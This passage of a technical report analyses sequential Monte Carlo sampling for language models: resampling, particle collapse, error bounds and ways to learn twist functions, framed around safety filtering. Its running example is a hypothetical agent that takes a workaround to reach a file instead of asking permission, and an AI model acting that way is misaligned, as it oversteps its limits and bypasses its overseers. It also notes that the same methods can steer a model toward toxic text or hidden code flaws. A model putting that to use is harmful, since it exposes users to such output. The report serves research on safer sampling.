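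SMC can only choose among blocks that the model has finished, so a safety filter intervenes later when blocks are longer. A block of 512 tokens is most of a page, long enough for a plan to turn harmful and reach its conclusion.

Many systems also skip resampling while the weights are still similar. Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the total number of particles. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted particles that would be equivalent to the current set. Until they resample, they multiply together each particle's weights from successive steps.

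### From importance sampling to SMC

If the algorithm never resamples along the way, the model writes K complete texts independently and the twists have no effect. When the base model is the proposal, each text's weight is its score, and the algorithm returns one text with probability proportional to that score. This method is importance sampling. With a yes-or-no scorer, it is equivalent to best-of-n whenever at least one text passes, because both pick at random among the texts that pass.

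Best-of-n and importance sampling behave differently when scores are graded. Suppose three of four candidates are harmful and score 1, while the fourth is safe and scores 2.72 (the exponential score for rewards of 0 and 1 with β = 1). Best-of-four returns the safe one. Importance sampling returns a harmful one 52% of the time. With more candidates, that figure approaches 14%, the harmful share in the target distribution, while the harmful share under best-of-n approaches zero. If the scorer is accurate and only safety matters, choosing the highest-scoring candidate is better. Many SMC systems also return the highest-scoring particle instead of drawing one by weight.

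Resampling helps by moving computation to better openings. With four particles, exact twists and a perfect scorer, SMC ends without a safe plan for the example agent in 0.6% of runs, compared with 0.9% for four independent plans. In more than half of the SMC failures, all four particles began with a workaround, and resampling could not introduce a better opening because it only copies openings that particles have already taken.

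The advantage grows when a good text requires several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose it requires two, each with a probability of one in ten. Ten independent samples include a good text in 9.6% of runs. In SMC with ten particles, at least one particle takes the first step in 65% of runs. If the twist function strongly favours that step, resampling fills nearly all ten places with copies of the particles that took it, and at least one copy takes the second step in about 65% of those runs. SMC therefore produces a good text in about 42% of all runs.

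Best-of-n can make a text at most n times more likely. SMC can exceed this limit because the increase can compound at every round of resampling, for bad texts as well as good ones. Suppose a hidden flaw in code requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, so its base probability is one in a million. Best-of-ten returns the flawed code at most once in 100,000 answers, however bad the scorer is. SMC with ten particles could return it in about 8% of runs if the twist function and the final scorer both strongly favour it.

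### Head-to-head tests

The published comparisons below measure correct answers, other task scores or sampling error. None of them counted harmful outputs.

To isolate the effect of resampling, Loula and colleagues ran the same system, with the same checks and ten particles, once as importance sampling and once as SMC. With SMC, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 41.9% at turning descriptions of an agent's aim into formal goals, and from 34.6% to 40.7% on Python data science problems. The average drug-likeness of generated molecules rose from 0.40 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on database queries did not differ significantly (61.8% and 62.0%). In three of the four tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling that used ten times as many particles. In these tasks a program can often detect a mistake in a partial answer, for example by running the code written so far, but harmful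 intent in a half-written plan may be harder to detect.

Puri and colleagues compared SMC, which they call particle filtering, with best-of-n and beam search. Beam search also scores partial solutions but always keeps those with the highest scores. In one case they report, the reward model scored the first step of a correct solution lower than the first step of a wrong one. Beam search would have discarded the correct solution, while random resampling gives it a chance of being kept. Each method used the same reward model and 32 generations per problem, and particle filtering also returned the final answer with the highest reward. Each cell gives the accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, followed by the number of problems solved out of 30 from AIME 2024, a harder contest.

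| Model | Best-of-n | Beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 67.8%; 1 | 76.2%; 5 | 79.3%; 6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct | 81.8%; 4 | 83.0%; 4 | 84.6%; 7 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B Instruct | 82.6%; 5 | 86.9%; 7 | 87.7%; 10 |

On MATH500, particle filtering beats best-of-n by 11.5 points for the weakest model and by 3 to 5 points for the others. Beam search comes within about 3 points of particle filtering for all three models, so most of the gain for the two larger, general models comes from scoring partial solutions, and less from sampling them at random. With another model, particle filtering also beats best-of-n on questions about financial documents (70.3% against 68.0%) and chemistry (84.2% against 80.9%).

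Averages like these could hide problems on which SMC does worse, but Golowich and colleagues compared the methods problem by problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH-500 problems and on most problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Here too, SMC returned the particle with the highest score, so the comparison is between best-of-n and a combination of SMC and best-of-n.

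Both methods generated 32 texts, but SMC used the reward model far more. Scoring a 2,048-token answer in blocks of at most 64 tokens takes at least 32 rounds, or more than 1,000 calls for 32 particles, while best-of-32 needs 32 calls. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, several times as many as the model that wrote the answers. The result therefore shows that SMC does better with the same number of texts, but best-of-n might catch up if it used the same amount of computation to generate and score more candidates.

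Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample from exactly, so that they could measure sampling error directly. They used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The base distribution was the model's output under the first prompt, and the score was a text's probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The target is then the model's output under the second prompt, and the optimal twist is the same ratio computed for a partial text.

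In one experiment, they distorted the optimal twist in 50 ways, for instance by shifting it towards a prompt that asked for the same story as a news article. They ran SMC 200 times with each version, using 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens. The sampling error rose with the distortion, with a correlation of 0.81. In another experiment, with 2 to 128 particles, SMC had a lower error than both best-of-n and importance sampling, and its error fell as particles were added. The error measure only compares the average log probabilities that the model gives to SMC's texts and to true target texts under the two prompts, so two quite different sets of texts could have the same averages. It also puts best-of-n at a disadvantage, because that method selects the highest-scoring text and does not try to match the target.

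Sequential Monte Carlo can also produce more correct answers while matching the target less closely. On ten MATH-500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the reward model's scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Sharper scores often moved the particles further from the target but produced more correct answers. They suspect that sharp scores remove wrong partial solutions more thoroughly but also lose some kinds of correct solution.

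Other comparisons with best-of-n are less favourable to SMC than they first appear. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report 78.7% for plain SMC and 60.9% for best-of-n on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using Qwen2.5-7B. But their SMC used a reward based partly on unit tests, while best-of-n ranked programs only by the probability the model assigned them, and the best-of-n figure follows an earlier paper. When they varied the number of samples from 2 to 128 on 82 of the problems, best-of-n and plain SMC both levelled off at 73%. A more elaborate version of SMC reached 94%. It estimates the value of some partial programs by having the model continue them a little further, and it rewrites weak duplicates.

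He, Guo and colleagues (2026) used both methods without an outside reward in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*. Their target raises the model's own probability for each text to the fourth power, which favours texts to which the model already gives a high probability. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.0% using SMC with 15 particles, compared with 68.5% using ordinary low-temperature sampling, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Best-of-n, which chose the most probable complete answer, did about as well. He, Guo and colleagues conclude that best-of-n may be a simple alternative for tasks in which the exact form of the target doesn't matter.

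## Why do the particles collapse onto a few ancestors, and what helps?

Running 32 particles is much less useful than making 32 separate attempts if one particle holds nearly all the weight or if all 32 are copies of the same early draft. Resampling keeps the weight from building up on one particle by copying particles, but over many rounds the copies replace every particle that began differently.

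### Uneven weights

Weight degeneracy is the state in which nearly all the weight sits on one or a few particles. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone:

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

The effective sample size equals the number of particles, K, when their weights are equal, and 1 when one particle has all the weight. If one of eight particles has 90% of the weight and the other seven share the rest equally, the squared weights add up to about 0.811. The effective sample size is then 1/0.811, or about 1.2, so writing eight texts gives a result hardly better than a single draw.

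If the algorithm never resamples, small differences between weights build up. Suppose each step multiplies a particle's weight by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. In a very large set of particles, the effective sample size drops to 14% of the number of particles after 50 steps and to 2% after 100. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) notes that without resampling, the variance of the estimates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

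### Lost ancestors

The simplest method is multinomial resampling, which fills each of the K places with an independent random draw from the current particles. This loses some particles by chance, even when the scorer gives them all the same score. If 16 particles have equal weights, one round leaves copies of only 10.3 of them on average.

After many rounds, all the survivors descend from one particle. Koskela and colleagues show that two particles have the same parent with probability 1/ESS, which is 1/16 here. While k lines of descent remain, k(k − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the next merger takes about 16/(k(k − 1)/2) rounds. Going from 16 lines to one therefore takes about 30 rounds, and the last merger takes more than half of that time. The time to a common ancestor grows in proportion to the number of particles and shrinks when the weights are uneven.

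If an SMC run with 16 particles resamples 48 times while writing a long answer, the final texts will typically share roughly their first third, word for word. This can't be detected from the effective sample size, because resampling makes all the weights equal again. Right after resampling, the effective sample size is 16 even if all 16 particles are copies of one text.

Resampling can copy one early scoring error into every surviving particle, which is dangerous for a safety filter. Suppose the particle with 90% of the weight in the earlier example has a flawed opening that the scorer overrated. After multinomial resampling, all eight particles contain that opening with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Later weights can correct the error only in the other 57% of cases, where at least one different opening survives. Best-of-eight, by contrast, always gives the final scorer eight independent openings.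 Agreement among particles is also weak evidence that a conclusion is right, since they may all have inherited it from the same ancestor.

### Resampling less often, and with less noise

One remedy is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, as Loula and colleagues do. In the example with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, a threshold of half the particles would trigger resampling about once every 18 steps. Between rounds of resampling, however, the model uses as much computation on texts with little weight as on promising ones.

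Another remedy is to make the number of copies less random. Systematic resampling lays the particles' weights end to end on a line of length 1, places K evenly spaced pointers along it from a single random starting point, and copies whichever particle each pointer hits. A particle that should get 7.2 copies on average gets either seven or eight, and if all the weights are equal, each particle gets exactly one copy. In the eight-particle example, the chance that the flawed opening takes all eight places falls from 43% to 20%. The method adds almost no computation.

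Systematic resampling and similar schemes slow the loss of ancestors but don't stop it. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any fixed set of weights, lines of descent merge more slowly under these schemes than under multinomial resampling. If the scores are constant, the lines need not merge at all. When the weights vary, the family trees take the same form as under multinomial resampling, but over a longer time. The gain is small if one particle dominates. In the eight-particle example, two random survivors have the same parent 80% of the time under systematic resampling and 81% under multinomial. *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) does, however, report edge cases in which multinomial resampling produces fewer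 mergers.

### Flattening the early scores

When one particle dominates, making the weights less extreme helps more. Tempering does this by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1 before resampling. In the eight-particle example, the leading particle has 63 times the weight of each of the others. Taking square roots reduces this to about 8 times, which lowers the leader's share from 90% to 53% and raises the effective sample size from 1.2 to 3.2. To keep the same target distribution, the algorithm must then give each resampled particle the square root of its original weight as its new weight. Tempering also keeps more of the texts that the scorer correctly rated as bad.

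Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that tempering is most useful early on, when process reward models tend to be overconfident. On 128 problems from MATH500, the scores for partial solutions of 1,000 tokens were consistently higher than the share of completions that turned out to be correct. The harm comes from large differences in score between partial solutions whose prospects are still similar. Overrating them all by the same factor would do no harm, because only relative weights matter.

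Their method, Entropic Particle Filtering, sets the amount of tempering automatically. It raises each weight to the power 1/τ, where the temperature τ is

τ = (K / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

at step t of T. The fewer particles carry the weight, the higher the temperature and the flatter the weights. In the experiments, tempering was active only in the first half of a run, and only when the effective sample size was at most half the number of particles, so τ never fell below 1. At the start of a run, τ would be about 6.5 in the eight-particle example, and the leader's share would fall from 90% to 21%. Halfway through, its share would be 34%.

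Look-ahead modulation is an optional addition in which the model writes one further step for each particle and the algorithm multiplies that step's score into the particle's weight. The algorithm then resamples and discards the extra step. This helps it detect some partial outputs that are about to go wrong, but it requires an extra pass of the model for every particle.

Giannone and colleagues tested both versions on the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over runs with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. They tested look-ahead only on the Qwen3 models, which they ran without the built-in reasoning mode.

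| Contest and model | Best-of-n | Plain particle filtering | Entropic | Entropic with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | – |
| 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 21.6 | 21.0 | – |
| 2024, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| 2024, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| 2025, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 19.8 | 25.1 | – |
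| 2025, Qwen3-0.6B | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

The entropic method beats plain particle filtering in six of the eight rows, and adding look-ahead improves the method in all four rows that include look-ahead. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and several of the gaps are smaller than that.

Giannone and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the entropic method's advantage is greatest with few particles. The method wins in all eight rows when they weight the average towards large particle counts, but in only four when they weight it towards small counts. Answer length seems to matter more. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, plain particle filtering was slightly ahead when answers could run to about 4,000 tokens (20.0% against 18.9%), but the entropic method was well ahead at 12,000 (38.9% against 26.6%).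 This fits the theory, since longer answers go through more rounds of resampling.

All these tests measured correct answers, not harm. The entropic method deliberately keeps low-scoring texts, and for the first 50 to 60 steps its particles scored lower on average than those of plain particle filtering. In a safety filter, the low-scoring texts would be the most suspect ones, so the final check would have to catch more of them. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can soften overconfident scores but can't correct for a scorer that is consistently wrong.

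### How many particles are enough?

Golowich and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of plain SMC that resamples at every step. They measure error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. An error of 0.1 means that no kind of output, harmful or harmless, is more than 10 percentage points more or less likely than it should be. In this report's notation, the bound is

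error ≤ √(C/K) · (H + √D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_{H−1})

It depends on four quantities:

- K is the number of particles.
- H is the horizon, meaning the number of steps in a complete text.
- C is the action-level coverage. At no step does the target make any continuation more than C times as likely as the base model does.
- D_h is the twist error after h steps. It equals the average of ψ/ψ* multiplied by the average of ψ*/ψ, minus 1, where both averages run over partial texts from the target. It is zero if the twist function ψ is exact.

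With 50 steps, a coverage of 2, exact twists and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound requires K = 2 · (50/0.1)² = 500,000 particles. If the twist were double its correct value on half of the target's partial texts and half its correct value on the rest, each D_h would be 0.56 and the bound would require about 1.5 million particles.

The upper bound gives a number of particles that is always enough under these conditions, but far fewer may be enough. For the two-step agent that can't access its file, C is 5, because a safe ending after a workaround is five times as likely in the target as in the base model. With ten particles and exact twists, the bound on total variation distance is 1.4, which is useless because that distance can't exceed 1. Yet ten particles brought the share of plans that ask for permission to within one percentage point of the target after resampling. Golowich and colleagues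 likewise point out that the twist errors in their experiments were far larger than the number of particles, yet SMC still made good use of the scores.

The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes SMC harder. In one experiment, Golowich and colleagues kept the twists exact and varied how far the target was from the base model by asking for the same story in 50 styles. SMC's error rose with that distance, as expected from the coverage term.

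Golowich and colleagues modify SMC so that, in theory, it needs fewer particles. A run that got stuck with bad openings tends to produce a low estimate of Z, so they accept each run with a probability proportional to its estimate and otherwise start again. If the twist is never wrong by more than a constant factor, the number of particles needed grows roughly in proportion to H instead of H², and the error shrinks exponentially as particles are added. The drawback is that the number of restarts is unpredictable.

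### What no amount of tuning can avoid

Golowich and colleagues also proved that plain SMC can need on the order of √H particles, even with exact twists. Their example is a text of 0s and 1s. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and every 1 doubles the final score, so each symbol in the target is a 1 with probability two thirds.

With ten particles, SMC writes a 1 only 65.1% of the time. It divides each particle's weight by the total weight of the set, which is highest when many particles have written a 1, so those 1s count for slightly too little. Over 100 symbols, the shortfall is about 1.5 ones, which is small compared with the normal variation between texts (a standard deviation of 4.7). Over 10,000 symbols, the shortfall is 153 and the standard deviation only 47, so SMC's texts are clearly different from the target's. The shortfall grows with H/K, where H is the text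 length and K the number of particles, and the normal variation grows with √H. K therefore has to grow at least as fast as √H to keep the error small.

For 50 steps, √H is about 7, while the upper bound is 500,000 particles. Even allowing for unknown constants, the theory leaves a very wide gap between the two.

A second lower bound covers every particle method that chooses its survivors at each step without using scores from later steps. If the twist can be wrong by a factor of up to about 20, such a method needs at least on the order of log H / log log H particles. The proof uses a scorer that shows whether a step was good only after the method has taken further steps, by which time the method may have discarded the right branch. A safety scorer could have the same weakness if the purpose of an innocent-looking step becomes clear only later.

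In practice this limit is very mild, because log H / log log H grows slowly. It is only about 5 for a million steps, and the exact threshold in the theorem is a quarter of that. The limit matters mainly because it shows that imperfect twists cause a problem that exact ones don't. With exact twists, one particle is enough if the algorithm samples each step correctly.

### Rejecting steps instead of reweighting them

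SMC with rejection sampling accepts or rejects each new step based on the ratio of the new twist to the old one, which removes the distortion in the example of 0s and 1s. For each draft, it picks a random particle from the current set, and it continues until it has accepted K texts. In the example, it would accept every 1 and half of the 0s, discarding a quarter of its drafts. Two thirds of the accepted symbols would then be 1s, whatever the other particles contain.

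Golowich and colleagues prove that the error of this method is at most

(√D₁ + √D₂ + … + √D_H) / √K

Unlike the earlier bound, this one has no standalone H term, so the error is zero when the twists are exact, even with a single particle. For the 50-step case where the twist is off by a factor of two in either direction, the bound requires about 135,000 particles instead of 1.5 million, not counting rejected drafts. The number of drafts grows with the largest jump in the twist that the algorithm has to allow for. The method still chooses survivors without looking ahead, so it can still keep the wrong particles when the scorer's informative scores come late.

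### Going back

Backtracking deals with delayed verdicts by deleting text. The algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single text and repeatedly makes a random choice between adding a step and removing the last one. It removes the last step with probability proportional to the twist of the current text, and adds a given new step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step multiplied by the twist of the longer text.

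With exact twists, the algorithm is equally likely to add to a text or remove from it when it is in the middle of the text. If the scorer has overrated the current text, the continuations score worse on average than the text itself, so the algorithm is more likely to go back. In the example agent, the reversed twists give 0.2 to asking for permission and 0.9 to a workaround, and the algorithm picks a workaround first 66% of the time. But only 20% of the endings from there are safe, so the weight is 0.9 for going back and 0.2 for going on, and the algorithm goes back 82% of the time. After asking for permission, it goes back only 18% of the time.

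If this continues for long enough, the finished plans follow the target exactly, and 91.3% of them start by asking for permission. As in SMC with many particles, bad twists slow the algorithm down but don't change what it converges to, as long as the final score is exact. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first complete text in their experiments, though they note that this can bias the results. In the agent example, 70% of plans would then start by asking, which is still much better than the 34% from an algorithm that follows the same twists and never goes back.

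The main drawback is time. If the twist is always within a constant factor of the correct value, the number of moves grows roughly as H². These moves must run one after another, while SMC can extend all its particles at once and finish in H rounds. If the twist is accurate only on average, the proven number of moves rises to about H⁵, and the guarantee is only that most of the target's typical texts don't become much too rare.

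The experiments were small and did not test for harm. In one, a model trained on strings of brackets had to complete openings unlike most of its training data. With a similar number of calls to the model, no setting of two simpler block-by-block methods beat backtracking on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. In another, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the lengths of the valid test cases with those in the target distribution, and found an error of 70 with backtracking and 92 without it. The two methods did not clearly differ in how well they matched the target's mix of data types.

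Backtracking and particle methods are closely related. Golowich and colleagues prove that the partial texts visited by a backtracking run have the same distribution as those in a version of SMC where each particle independently produces a random number of offspring. The difference is that backtracking explores the branches one at a time instead of in parallel.

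## What does a good twist function cost to learn?

A poor twist function doesn't change what SMC or backtracking converges to, but it makes every request more expensive, because the algorithm needs more particles or more moves. Learning a better one also takes computation, mostly before the system goes into use. (Developers can instead prompt a judge model for the estimates, an option that matters mainly for agents.)

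### Why nobody can compute the optimal twist

The optimal twist averages the final score over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50 tokens still to come, there are 10²⁵⁰ of them. Zhao and colleagues also write the optimal twist as a recursion:

ψₜ*(x₁…xₜ) = sum over next tokens of p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) · ψₜ₊₁*(x₁…xₜ₊₁)

This takes only one sum over the vocabulary, but each term requires another optimal twist, which depends on the twists one token later. The scorer supplies the value directly only at the last token.

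The obvious substitute for a learned twist function is a rollout, in which the model finishes the partial text and the scorer rates the result. Averaging the scores from several rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of the optimal twist, but it requires generating much more text. If a text has 50 steps and the algorithm runs four rollouts after each step except the last, each particle needs 196 rollouts and 196 calls to the scorer. A rollout generates about half a text on average, so the rollouts for each particle add up to 98 full-length texts.

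Four rollouts are also very few. In the agent example, 20% of the plans that begin with a workaround end safely. Four rollouts from a workaround all end in harm 41% of the time, which makes the estimated twist zero and permanently removes the particle. Estimating a probability of one half with a standard error of 2% of its value takes 2,500 rollouts, and estimating a probability of 1% with the same relative error takes about 250,000.

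### Four ways to train a twist

The simplest method, direct regression, trains a network to predict the final score from a partial text. The base model writes complete texts, the scorer rates them, and training minimizes the average of

(ψ(x₁…xₜ) − s(x))²

over the partial texts they contain. The mean is the prediction with the smallest squared error, so with enough data the network approaches the optimal twist. Of the plans that begin by asking for permission, 90% score 1 and the rest score 0, so the best prediction is 0.9. A related method, FUDGE, treats the score as a yes-or-no label and trains the network as a classifier. Both need complete texts from the base model, and each text supplies an example at every length.

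Soft reinforcement learning uses the recursion instead. It minimizes the average of

[log ψ(x₁…xₜ) − log(sum over next tokens of p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) · ψ(x₁…xₜ₊₁))]²

and, at the last token, matches log ψ to the logarithm of the real score. The training texts can come from any source, but the method needs the base model's next-token probabilities. Information about the scores has to work its way back from the last token, so an error in a late estimate spreads to earlier ones. Scores of exactly zero cause trouble too, because zero has no logarithm.

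A method called SIXO uses density-ratio classification instead of predicting scores. It trains a classifier to distinguish partial texts in the target distribution from partial texts in the base distribution. The loss is −log(ψ/(1 + ψ)) on a target text and −log(1/(1 + ψ)) on a base text. The best possible ψ is the ratio of the two probabilities, σ(x₁…xₜ)/p(x₁…xₜ), which equals the optimal twist divided by Z. In the agent example, 91.3% of safe plans begin by asking, compared with 70% of all plans, a ratio of 1.30. Workarounds begin 8.7% of safe plans and 30% of all plans, a ratio of 0.29. The first ratio is 4.5 times the second, and the optimal twists, 0.9 and 0.2, differ by the same factor. SMC needs only relative values, so dividing by Z makes no difference.

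Zhao and colleagues introduced a fourth method, contrastive twist learning. Multiplying the base probabilities by the current twist and normalizing gives a twisted distribution πₜ for each length t. Training minimizes

KL(σ₁ ‖ π₁) + KL(σ₂ ‖ π₂) + … + KL(σ_T ‖ π_T)

where σₜ is the target distribution over the first t tokens. Each update raises log ψ on samples from the target and lowers it on samples from the twisted distribution. Suppose the twist starts out equal for both of the agent's openings. Then 91.3% of the target samples begin by asking, but only 70% of the twisted samples do. Training raises the twist for asking and lowers the other until the two shares match. A KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes a twist that gives little weight to texts the target contains. Zhao and colleagues hope that this stops SMC from dropping promising texts too early.

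### Learning from rare endings

The last two methods need samples from the target, which the twist is meant to help find. If these samples are common enough, rejection sampling can find them. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run SMC with the current twist and weight the finished texts by their real scores.

Using the twist to find its own training examples can go wrong early in training, when the twist is still useless. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, adapted contrastive learning to masked diffusion models, which start with a fully masked text and fill it in over several passes. In one task, the goal was to generate toxic text, and a second classifier that played no part in training scored the results. With four particles, the trained sampler's toxicity score was 0.21 when the untrained twist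 had guided the search for training examples from the start, and 0.81 when rollouts had guided the search throughout training.

A learned twist saves the most computation when the target is rare, but a rare target also provides the fewest training examples. Suppose a model produces something harmful once in 10,000 runs. A rejection filter with a perfect scorer then needs 1.0001 draws on average, so a twist for safety could save almost nothing. A twist for harm would be more useful, either to find harmful outputs for testing or to warn early that a half-written plan is turning harmful. But 1,000 training texts from this model have only a 9.5% chance of including a harmful one. Without one, all the scores are identical, so regression learns a constant, and contrastive training has no positive examples. A twist for safety is hard to learn for the same reason when a prompt nearly always leads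 to harm, because safe endings are then rare.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues varied the number and rewards of the positive examples used to train a twist function. With a sixteenth of the usual number, the toxicity score with four particles fell from 0.81 to 0.50. With 16 particles it fell less, from 0.93 to 0.80. When they trained only on the lowest-reward tenth of the positive examples, the score was 0.12 with either number of particles. A developer who trains a harm twist on mildly unpleasant text may therefore get one that hardly responds to serious harm.

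### The toxic-story experiment

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested learned twists on a deliberately harmful target. They gave TinyStories, a small model that writes simple stories, the opening "Once upon a time, there was a" and targeted only continuations that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. These were so rare that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of samples to find one.

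SMC's accuracy can be measured using its estimate of Z. The logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, but it is too high on average if the algorithm forces one particle to follow an exact sample from the target, which rejection sampling can supply. The gap between the two averages limits how far SMC's output can be from the target, so a small gap is evidence of nearly exact sampling even when Z is unknown.

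Importance sampling from the base model generally found no story that met the threshold. SMC with a learned twist and the base model as its proposal came close to the target once it had enough particles. When Zhao and colleagues built the twist into the next-token probabilities, they reached the same accuracy with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no difference because the proposal already included the twist. These particle counts exclude the computation used for training.

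In a second set of tests, they compared training methods by drawing single texts, without resampling. The targets were toxic stories, one-star reviews, and passages that had to lead into a given continuation (infilling). The table gives the KL divergence of the sampler from the target, where zero is a perfect match. The methods in the last two rows train the sampler directly and produce no twist. DPG raises the probability of target samples, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

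| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Density-ratio classification (SIXO) | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Score prediction (FUDGE) | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

Contrastive learning did best on the first two tasks, where most methods had only approximate target samples or none. On infilling, exact target samples were easy to produce, and DPG did best with them. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how easily a developer can collect real examples of the target. Using more particles can also narrow the differences between methods. On toxic text, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that with four particles contrastive training scored far higher than regression (0.81 against 0.54), but with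 16 both scored 0.93.

The toxic-story experiment produced harmful text rather than preventing it, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a single change of sign turns a method for sampling harmless text into one for sampling harmful text. The reverse is also possible. If a twist gives the probability h of a harmful ending, the twist for a safe ending is 1 − h. However, density-ratio and contrastive twists are correct only up to a constant factor, so a developer would have to estimate the overall rate of harm before subtracting from 1.

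### How errors compound over a long text

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, worked out how accurate a twist has to be. They measure its Bellman error, or how far it departs from the recursion in a single step. A twist has Bellman error ε if its value for every partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average twist value one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The optimal twist has an error of zero. The reversed twist in the agent example gives 0.2 to asking for permission, although 90% of those plans end safely. This value is too low by a factor of 4.5, so ε is at least 3.5.

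A twist function's errors multiply across steps if they all point the same way. If it overrates a text by 5% at each of 50 steps, the total error is a factor of 1.05⁵⁰, or 11.5. At 2% a step, the factor is 2.7. To keep the total within a factor of 2, the error can be at most 1.4% a step over 50 steps and 0.07% a step over 1,000. The permitted error per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

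Zhu and Lu prove that accuracy of this order is enough for SMC to run in reasonable time. If L is the largest factor by which the twist can rise or fall in one step, the following number of particles keeps the total variation distance from the target below δ:

K = L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

When ε is of order 1/T, the power of 1 + ε stays below a fixed number however long the text gets, so the number of particles grows in proportion to T and the running time in proportion to T². With L = 2, 50 steps and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 16,000 particles for an exact twist, about 5 million for an error of 2% a step, and about 27 billion for 5%. As with the bound from Golowich and colleagues, far fewer may be enough.

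Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound for every algorithm that can only draw next steps from the base model and look up twist values. To get within a distance of 1/3 of the target on every possible problem, such an algorithm needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). This growth is exponential if the error per step stays the same as texts get longer. With a 5% error, the expression is about 5 at 50 steps and 12 million at 500. If nothing is known about the twist's accuracy, L replaces 1 + ε, which is far worse. Both figures describe the hardest problems Zhu and Lu could construct, and real text may be much easier.

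The theorem's conditions are strict. The error limit applies to every partial text, including ones the model would almost never write, whereas training reduces the average error on the texts in its data. The limit on L also rules out scores of zero, so the theorem covers graded scores but not a filter that gives harmful outputs no weight.

Using a single particle requires an even more accurate twist. Zhu and Lu bound the error by 2Tε when the algorithm samples each step in proportion to the base probability times the twist, without any later correction. Over 50 steps, keeping this bound at 0.1 would require an error of at most 0.1% a step. They propose a correction that generates a whole new text in this way, then replaces the current text with it with a probability that depends on the weights of both. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many particles under the SMC formula, but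 only about three times as many replacement attempts.

### When a worse twist gives better answers

These theorems concern how closely SMC matches the target, but users usually care more about whether an answer is correct or safe. When Golowich and colleagues sharpened a reward model's scores on ten MATH-500 problems, accuracy and the measured twist error often rose together. They measured accuracy on a randomly chosen final particle. Choosing the highest-scoring particle could have hidden the twist's effect by correcting some of its mistakes.

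If sharp scores make SMC miss some kinds of correct solution, as they suspect, that would explain the larger error. The error is measured as a χ² divergence, which becomes very large when SMC samples any part of the target distribution far too rarely, even if it still produces many correct solutions.

The agent example shows the same effect. Squaring the exact twists turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.81 and 0.04. After resampling with many particles, 98% of plans then begin by asking for permission, compared with 91.3% in the target. But only 11% of the completed plans are harmful before the final weights are applied, down from 16% with the exact twists. This tradeoff might well be acceptable for a safety filter, which doesn't need to preserve every kind of safe plan.

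Sharpening only helps if the scorer ranks the openings correctly. With the reversed twists, squaring raises the harmful share from 56% to 73% before the final weights are applied. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the theory for problems like these should aim to cover some part of the target instead of matching all of it. Until such a theory exists, developers still have to measure harm directly, even when a low Bellman error suggests that sampling is accurate.

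### Paying for the twist in advance

Amortisation means spending compute once on training so that every later sample needs less. Kim, Yoon and colleagues add the twist to the base model as a small extra output on its last layer, which lengthens each pass by about 5% at most. They compared this with SMC that scores rollouts at every step, and calculated how many samples a user would have to draw before the compute saved matched the compute spent on training.

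| Task | Seconds per sample, rollouts | Seconds per sample, learned twist | Training hours | Samples to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
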